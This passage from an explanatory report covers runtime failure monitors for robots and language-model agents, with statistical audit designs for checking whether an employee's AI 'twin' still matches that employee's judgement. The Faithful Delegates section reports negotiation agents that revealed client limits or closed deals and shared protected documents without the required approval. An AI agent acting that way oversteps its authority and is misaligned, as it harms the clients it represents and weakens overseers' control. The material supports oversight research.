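Sentinel therefore adds a model that uses video of the run and a description of the task to classify whether the robot is making progress. Using both checks raised the detection rate in those tests to 93%, but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and flagged one of ten successful runs. On average, it raised the alarm 9.6 seconds into the run. Agia and colleagues designed it to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

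A similar model could check an analyst's copy against a description of good work, but that would measure competence, not agreement with the analyst.

### Later robot monitors

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns novelty scores from successful runs and lets the threshold vary during a run. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs left unflagged, so guessing gives 50%. With the best novelty score for each test, FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A developer has to choose the novelty score beforehand, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

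In simulations, FAIL-Detect's fastest alarms usually came before an average successful run would have ended, while Sentinel's consistency check typically raised its alarms after that point. But when real robots worked in changed conditions, such as with a towel of a new colour, thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes led to alarms on nearly every run.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor designed to reduce such false alarms. It raises an alarm only if, over a short period, the inputs are unfamiliar and the sampled plans are widely scattered. The table gives averages over five tasks, with alarm time as a share of the time limit.

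| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The 91% came from the sensitive thresholds, but the conformal limit on false alarms applies only to the stricter ones. Even the stricter thresholds flagged more than the 1% to 10% of successful runs that Römer and colleagues had aimed for. One likely reason is that the tests included changed conditions, which the limit doesn't cover.

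*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to estimate how likely a robot's run is to fail, using the robot model's internal activity just before each action. The training requires failed runs as well as successful ones. The paper measures accuracy as the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, which is 50% for guessing. In simulation, accuracy was 78% on tasks left out of the training. On a real robot, it was 87% on familiar tasks and only 64% on new ones. A developer could train a similar network for an analyst's copy on cases where the analyst had agreed or disagreed with the copy before handover.

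Researchers disagree about how early this detector's warnings come. *SAFE* reports that in some simulations the alarms came before people reviewing the video would have taken over. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that one version of the detector raised its alarms late in three of four settings, in one case by 27% of the run's length. The two papers timed the alarms against different reference points. The reviewers in *SAFE* sometimes waited for several failed attempts, while *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used a language model to mark when each failure began. The version tested in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also adds up its scores during the run, which favours late alarms.

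The monitor *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the actions that a robot policy outputs, so it would suit a company that can't inspect its provider's model. It beat earlier methods by 9.0% in early detection on unfamiliar tasks. *Rewind-IL* (2026) responds to an alarm by returning the robot to an intermediate state that it has checked is safe, but a copy can't undo an email it has already sent to a client.

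### How many alarms are real

Suppose an analyst's copy makes 200 decisions a day, five days a week, and two of the week's 1,000 decisions are real lapses. A monitor detects 90% of lapses and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other decisions. In an average week, this gives

- real alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alarms: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98
- share of alarms that are real: 1.8 / 11.78 = 15%.

About one in six or seven alarms is real, and the monitor misses one lapse every five weeks. The next table shows what a lower false-alarm rate would achieve if detection stayed at 90%, although in practice a monitor with a stricter threshold usually detects fewer lapses.

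| False alarms per decision | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 2.0 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 95% |

Robotics papers usually count false alarms per run. If an agent makes 200 decisions a day and false alarms are independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per decision produces at least one false alarm on 87% of days. Reducing that to 5% of days would require a rate of about 0.026% per decision.

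Tests with equal numbers of successes and failures also make alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. In the chair test, 10 of Sentinel's 11 alarms were real. If the robot failed in only one run in 100 and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Whether the false alarms are worth tolerating depends on their cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate the false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting a robot stops paying off. In simplified form, it is

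p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per detected failure) / (cost per false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures detected. For the two robot policies they tested, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. Real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing. In none of 15 comparisons was acting on their alarms cheaper than never intervening.

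This calculation assumes that a failed run wastes only time, so an office that could also lose a client might accept more false alarms. If a colleague needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the 11.78 weekly alarms take about 118 minutes. Checking them is worthwhile if each detected lapse saves more than about 65 minutes of work. The colleague may be unable to tell which alarms are real, because that requires knowing what the analyst would have done.

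### Monitors for language models and personal twins

Software could monitor a copy that answers mail in similar ways. It could have the copy draft each reply several times and compare the drafts by meaning. It could also ask the copy the same questions about values every week and compare the answers with those from handover. Rerunning a fixed set of old messages could reveal that the provider has replaced the model, but not whether the new one behaves more like the analyst.

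Counting each kind of action is even simpler. Suppose a manager refuses 10% of requests, and the copy handles 1,000 requests a week. If the requests are independent and their mix doesn't change, the weekly number of refusals has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9.5. An alarm that triggers below 72 or above 128 refusals would go off falsely in about one week in 370. If the copy's refusal rate fell to 5%, it would refuse about 50 requests a week and trigger the alarm almost every week. A week of unusually reasonable requests could also trigger the alarm, even if the copy hadn't changed.

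The robot results don't show how well any of this would work for a personal twin. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls for software that detects when a personal agent drifts from its user's intent and monitors it for anomalous behaviour, but it is a position paper and tests no such monitor.

Of the drift measures described earlier, language-model judges agreed fairly well with human raters. But they compare a copy with an assigned description, and the Assistant Axis compares it with a standard assistant, so neither compares the copy with the person it imitates.

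A signal that works in one field may also fail in another. *SAFE* tested four measures from language-model research that use the probabilities of a model's output tokens. On unfamiliar robot tasks, they averaged between 54% and 62%, not far above guessing. Alarms can also do harm in language-model agents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite a study in which interventions helped some failing runs succeed but disrupted others that were succeeding.

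### Divergence that leaves no trace

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for checking robot policies. It concludes that signals from the model itself are the easiest to obtain, but they describe the model and are only indirectly related to how well it does the task. These signals can be even less related to a particular person's judgement.

Suppose two analysts have identical records up to handover, and their identical copies then receive identical mail. A month later, one analyst becomes stricter about suppliers and the other doesn't. Both copies still have the same inputs, outputs and internal signals, so a monitor that uses only these must treat them alike. Whatever its threshold, it either misses the change in one analyst or raises a false alarm about the other. Evidence about the analyst's life might help, but language models were poor at inferring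 changed preferences from such evidence.

A copy that was wrong from the start can be just as hard to detect. If it has always rejected too few suppliers, and does so consistently on familiar requests, novelty and disagreement may not rise. The closest measured example is the steady failures that Sentinel's consistency check mostly missed.

The company therefore learns little about the analyst from a lack of alarms. Suppose the company estimates a 20% chance that the analyst has changed their mind about suppliers. If the change doesn't affect the mail the copy receives, the monitor is equally likely to raise no alarm whether or not the analyst has changed their mind, so after a year without alarms the estimate should still be 20%.

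## Checking the copy against the person after handover

The company can check whether the analyst still agrees with the copy by having the analyst decide some of the copy's cases without seeing its decisions. This takes little time, but small details of the procedure can change the result considerably.

### An audit step by step

1. Software draws a random sample of the decisions the copy has actually made, giving costly kinds of decision a higher chance of selection.
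2. The software restores each case as it stood just before the copy decided, with the messages, files and figures available at that moment.
3. The analyst reads the case without the copy's answer and records a choice, how sure they are, and any fact they used that isn't in the case.
4. Some weeks later, the analyst gets a few of the same cases again, mixed with new ones.
5. A colleague counts how often the copy's choice matched the analyst's, and how often the analyst's second choice matched the first.

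The cases have to come from the copy's own work because the analyst's old mail only tests the copy in situations the analyst brought about. But a purely random sample would contain very few of the rare decisions that matter most. Suppose the copy makes 1,000 decisions a week, of which 20 concern large purchases, and the analyst audits 20 a week. Random sampling would pick out a large purchase about once every two and a half weeks.

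If the analyst instead audits ten large purchases and ten routine decisions a week, ten weeks produce 100 of each. Say the copy matches the analyst on 60 of the purchases and 90 of the routine decisions. The plain average is 75%, but purchases are only 2% of the copy's work, so its overall agreement is

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 90% = 89.4%.

If a disagreement about a large purchase costs 50 times as much as a routine one, large purchases still account for 80% of the total cost of disagreement. Over-sampling them raises the standard error of the overall figure from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The software should also sort cases by the request, not the copy's answer, because an audit that over-sampled only approved purchases would rarely include one that the copy wrongly refused.

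Restoring the case keeps hindsight out of the comparison, since an analyst who knows that a supplier has since gone bankrupt will refuse it. If the analyst relied on an unrecorded phone call, a mismatch may mean that the copy lacked information, not judgement. Xu and colleagues also compare the copy with an ordinary work agent that merely knows the person's preferences. If that agent matches the analyst as often as the copy does, there is no evidence that the copy has captured any of the analyst's judgement beyond those preferences.

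Showing the analyst the copy's answer and asking whether it is acceptable may inflate the copy's score without saving time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of review with 410 crowdworkers, who sorted excerpts from community conversations by theme. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these labels to grade the language model, its score rose significantly. The workers felt more confident with suggestions but weren't faster.

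Such *anchoring* would also hide part of a decline in agreement. If the analyst accepts the copy's choice in half the cases where they would otherwise have chosen differently, true agreement of 80% would be measured as 90%, and 70% as 85%, so a ten-point fall would appear as a five-point fall.

People may also behave differently when they know someone is recording them. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how its lead author, who has a speech impairment and types to communicate, logged seven months of his own messages to train a model. While the app was recording, he avoided swear words and certain jokes. An analyst may similarly take more care over an audited case than over ordinary mail, so the audit may compare the copy with the analyst at their most attentive.

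The repeated cases measure the analyst's own consistency, which is the denominator of normalised accuracy. If the copy matches the analyst on 78% of cases and the analyst repeats their own choice on 80% of repeats, much of the disagreement may come from the analyst's inconsistency. With only 30 repeats, though, that 80% has a standard error of about seven points, so the company has to collect repeats over several months.

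### How many decisions to audit

Suppose the copy matched the analyst on 80% of decisions at handover, and the company wants to detect a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the normal approximation for such problems. Here it gives

n = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.10)² = ((0.658 + 0.386) / 0.10)² ≈ 109.

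The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting a drop. At four audited decisions a day, the audit takes roughly 27 days, and the company should act if the copy matches the analyst on 80 or fewer of the 109 cases. If the copy makes 200 decisions a day, it will have made about 5,450 by then. If its agreement with the analyst fell from 80% to 70% at the start, the drop will have added about 545 decisions that differ from what the analyst would have chosen.

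The number of decisions needed to detect a fall depends mostly on its size. A fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 29 decisions to detect, while a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 419, or 105 days. With the anchored answers described above, the company would be looking for a fall from 90% to 85%, which takes about 253 decisions.

These figures assume that the company knows the 80% exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an audit at handover, it needs about 230 decisions then and another 230 later. The figures also assume that cases are independent, so four decisions from one email thread provide less information than four from different threads. One NIST criterion for using the normal approximation is at least five expected cases of each outcome, so a copy that agrees with the person 99% of the time needs an audit of at least 500 decisions.

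### Checking the results every day

A company that runs the test for 109 decisions can't also run it every evening and stop at the first bad result, because each extra run adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests allow continuous checking.

One such test keeps a running number that starts at 1. The company multiplies it by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, after each disagreement and by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, after each agreement. Each factor is the probability of that result at 70% agreement divided by its probability at 80%. If the true rate is 80% or higher, the number doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks it. A number with this property is called an *e-value*.

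Suppose the analyst audits 20 decisions each week and disagrees with six. The e-value then grows by a factor of 1.5⁶ × 0.875¹⁴, or about 1.76, per week.

| End of week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-value | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 16.7 | 29.4 |

The company's alarm goes off in the sixth week. On average, it takes about 110 decisions to detect 70% agreement, similar to the fixed test, but only about 24 decisions, or six days, to detect a drop to 50%.

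The e-value is less suitable if the copy works well at first and declines later. Ten weeks with four disagreements each would reduce it to 0.006, and it would have to climb back from there. *CUSUM* avoids this by resetting the number to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The name is short for cumulative sum, because the usual version adds logarithms instead of multiplying. With the alarm still at 20, CUSUM detects a fall to 70% after roughly 80 decisions on average, however long the copy worked well before. But the company loses the lifetime limit on false alarms and can expect one about every 800 decisions while agreement stays at 80%.

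If the company over-samples large purchases, it should keep a separate count for them, with their own starting rate. A single unweighted count would rise or fall with the mix of cases in the audit.

### Finding out which of the two has changed

A fall in agreement between the copy and the analyst doesn't show which of them has changed. To find out, the company can ask both a set of questions at handover, save their answers, and ask both the same questions again later.

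| Copy's answers to the old questions | Analyst's answers to the old questions | Most likely explanation | First thing to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | New kinds of cases, or an old disagreement that now comes up more often | Ask the analyst about recent cases |
| Changed | Same | The copy has drifted, perhaps through retraining or a replaced model | Restore the earlier version |
| Same | Changed | The analyst has changed | Decide whether the copy should follow, then collect new answers |
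| Changed | Changed | Both have changed, together or apart | Compare their new answers with each other |

The analyst or the copy should count as changed only if their answers differ from the original ones by more than their usual inconsistency. Suppose that, two weeks after handover, the analyst repeats 85 of 100 original answers and the copy repeats 95. A year later, the analyst repeats 84 and the copy repeats 70. The copy has probably drifted, while the analyst's answers are about as stable as before.

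The company should ask the copy the questions twice, once in a fresh session and once in a branch of its current session that is then discarded, as in the snapshot-then-probe method. If only the answers from the branch have changed, clearing the context may be enough. The questions must stay out of the copy's training data, or it may reproduce the stored answers. The analyst may also remember some of their earlier answers, which would hide a real change of mind, so a large set of unremarkable cases works better than a few striking ones.

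If the analyst and the copy have both changed and now agree more than before, the analyst may have adapted to the copy. Comparing their new answers with their old ones shows how much each has changed.

### Evidence from copies in use

No published field study appears to have tracked how often a twin's decisions match a living person's independent choices over weeks or months. Each of the closest studies lacks at least one part of such an audit. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared twins with new answers from the same people but did not test delegated decisions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* covered 16 survey waves, but the researchers built and tested the twins afterwards. Li and colleagues followed real people for 13 weeks but tested their models on invented users.

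Of these studies, Weinberg's used a personal model the longest. After training the model on his messages, he used its suggestions every day for three months. He composed 6,564 messages and accepted a suggestion in 153 of them, usually in full. Accepting a suggestion didn't always mean that it matched what he had planned to say. He accepted one completion about how a study had analysed its responses because it was accurate and helpful, although he hadn't intended to make that point. The model only completed text he had started to type and never acted alone, so the study took place before handover as this report defines it.

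In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies acted alone for only a week. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' real belongings without asking them to approve any deal. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The purchase matched his taste, but he probably would not have made it himself.

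The employees' satisfaction was a poor guide to how well their agents had done. In parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than a Haiku agent, with a median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 was perfectly fair. People's general impressions of their twins have the same weakness. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports that 60.7% of surveyed crowdworkers said their twin's recommendations often matched their choices and 1.1% said they always did, but these impressions can't be checked without blind answers.

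An agent can also get a good result while breaching the person's instructions. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. The client set one limit for offers the agent could accept alone and another below which it must never agree. In between, the agent had to ask. Across all models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty, for example by revealing the client's limit to the other side. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful overall, but a closed deal didn't show that the agent had followed its instructions. For this reason, Xu and colleagues also want evaluators to check that a twin stays within its agreed authority. For example, a purchase may need a manager's signature even if it is sensible and exactly what the analyst would have chosen.

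### Replacing some of the person's answers with predictions

An audit would take less work if a model could supply some of the analyst's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026) examines this possibility for behavioural research. It defines *statistical substitutability* as how much twins' predictions can reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid estimate of a particular quantity.

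*Prediction-powered inference* averages a model's predictions over many cases and corrects that average using a smaller set of cases with human answers. The correction removes any bias in the predictions, while using the predictions reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. When estimating the difference between two experimental groups, ρ has to be the correlation within each group. Otherwise a twin could score well just by predicting how the groups differ.

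Across 12 experiments with the Twin-2K-500 twins, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, which can reduce the variance by at most 6.7%. A study that recruited only 90% of its intended participants would need a correlation of about 0.316 to make up the difference (0.316² is 0.10), so the twins couldn't replace even the last tenth of the human answers.

In an experiment on how wording affects people's choices, the twins showed an average effect of 0.94 standard deviations, close to the human 0.76, but the correlation between the twins and the people they copied was only 0.003. The researchers then tried questions about how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, where a person's party is directly relevant. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.222, and no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%.

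These results concern groups of people, but the formula also applies to an audit of one person. Suppose a second model predicts, for every decision the copy makes, whether the analyst would agree. If its predictions correlate with the analyst's real verdicts at 0.26, the audit needs about 102 decisions instead of 109. Halving the audit would require a correlation of 0.71, and a model that predicted the analyst's verdicts that well would probably make a better copy than the one under audit.

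### When nobody can ask the person

If the person has died or can't be reached, the company can still test the copy against the person's past decisions, provided it kept some out of training. Suppose it sealed 200 of the analyst's decisions before handover. It can give the copy those cases every few months and check whether its choices have changed. But the set contains no new kinds of cases, and it can't show how the analyst's views would have developed. It also becomes less useful if developers repeatedly adjust the copy to score better on it.

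For new cases, the company could ask somebody who knew the person well to predict the person's choice. The best evidence on how accurate such predictions are comes from medicine. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which relatives and other surrogates predicted which treatments a patient would want. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

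A stand-in with this accuracy makes an audit much less sensitive. Take yes-or-no decisions and suppose the stand-in's mistakes are unrelated to the copy's. If the copy agrees with the absent person 80% of the time, it agrees with the stand-in

0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 60.8%

of the time, because the two also match when both are wrong. If the copy's true agreement falls to 70%, its agreement with the stand-in falls only to 57.2%. Detecting that difference takes about 1,150 decisions instead of 109. If the stand-in and the copy tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement also overstates how well the copy matches the person.

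Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model trained on a patient's own writings and records to predict which treatment the patient would choose. They were partly responding to criticism of an earlier proposal to use the preferences of similar patients. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compared that earlier proposal with convicting a defendant on statistics about a group, and argued that anyone who objects to such evidence in court should also worry about using it to choose a patient's treatment. A model trained on the patient's own words avoids part of this objection.

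A patient's emails and social media posts may reveal little about how they would choose when seriously ill, and the twins that Ahn and colleagues tested inferred little about people's specific preferences from records on other subjects. Even an accurate prediction may leave out the patient's reasons, which a relative could at least try to explain to a doctor.

Such a predictor is also a weaker check on a copy if developers train both on the same records, because it will probably share many of the copy's mistakes. For example, an analyst's copy might approve a supplier, and the predictor might predict that the analyst would approve it too, because the records leave out the phone call that led the analyst to refuse.

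### After a failed audit

The quickest response is to reduce what the copy may do alone. Wu and colleagues propose setting an agent's autonomy separately for each area of work and letting the user withdraw it at any time.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence on when an agent should ask before acting. Twenty computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted it to ask first when it was about to email a professor, rating the need for approval at 4.65 out of 5. An email is visible to others and can't be taken back. The students were less concerned about approval when the agent checked files before an assignment deadline, even though the stakes were higher, perhaps because they could verify the result themselves. The sample is small, but the distinction fits a copy whose mistakes only the analyst can recognise.

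A written instruction not to buy may not stop the copy from buying. In Liu's negotiations, models made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. In the one model Liu tested further, neither better instructions nor a check in the software substantially increased the share of negotiations that the agent handled faithfully. The company may therefore need to remove the copy's access to the purchasing system.

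If the analyst is available, the company can also resume correction, since the audit has already produced the kind of data that DAgger needs. The company can't test the repaired copy on cases it used for training, so it needs new ones. It should restore the copy's authority only after agreement has recovered on those new cases. Confirming the recovery takes about as many decisions as detecting the fall did.

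Retraining the copy doesn't correct the work it has already done. Xu and colleagues recommend recording the sources, assumptions and later decisions linked to each piece of work. A colleague can then start by checking the purchases and forecasts that others are still using, instead of rereading everything since the last successful audit.

The company should retire the copy if correction keeps failing, if checking it takes more time than it saves, or if the person withdraws their consent. Retirement may also be right when the person can't answer questions and most of the work now differs from anything in their records, because the company can't tell whether the copy still represents them. A colleague has to take over its unfinished work and promises, and clients who believed they were relying on the analyst's judgement need to know who now makes the decisions.
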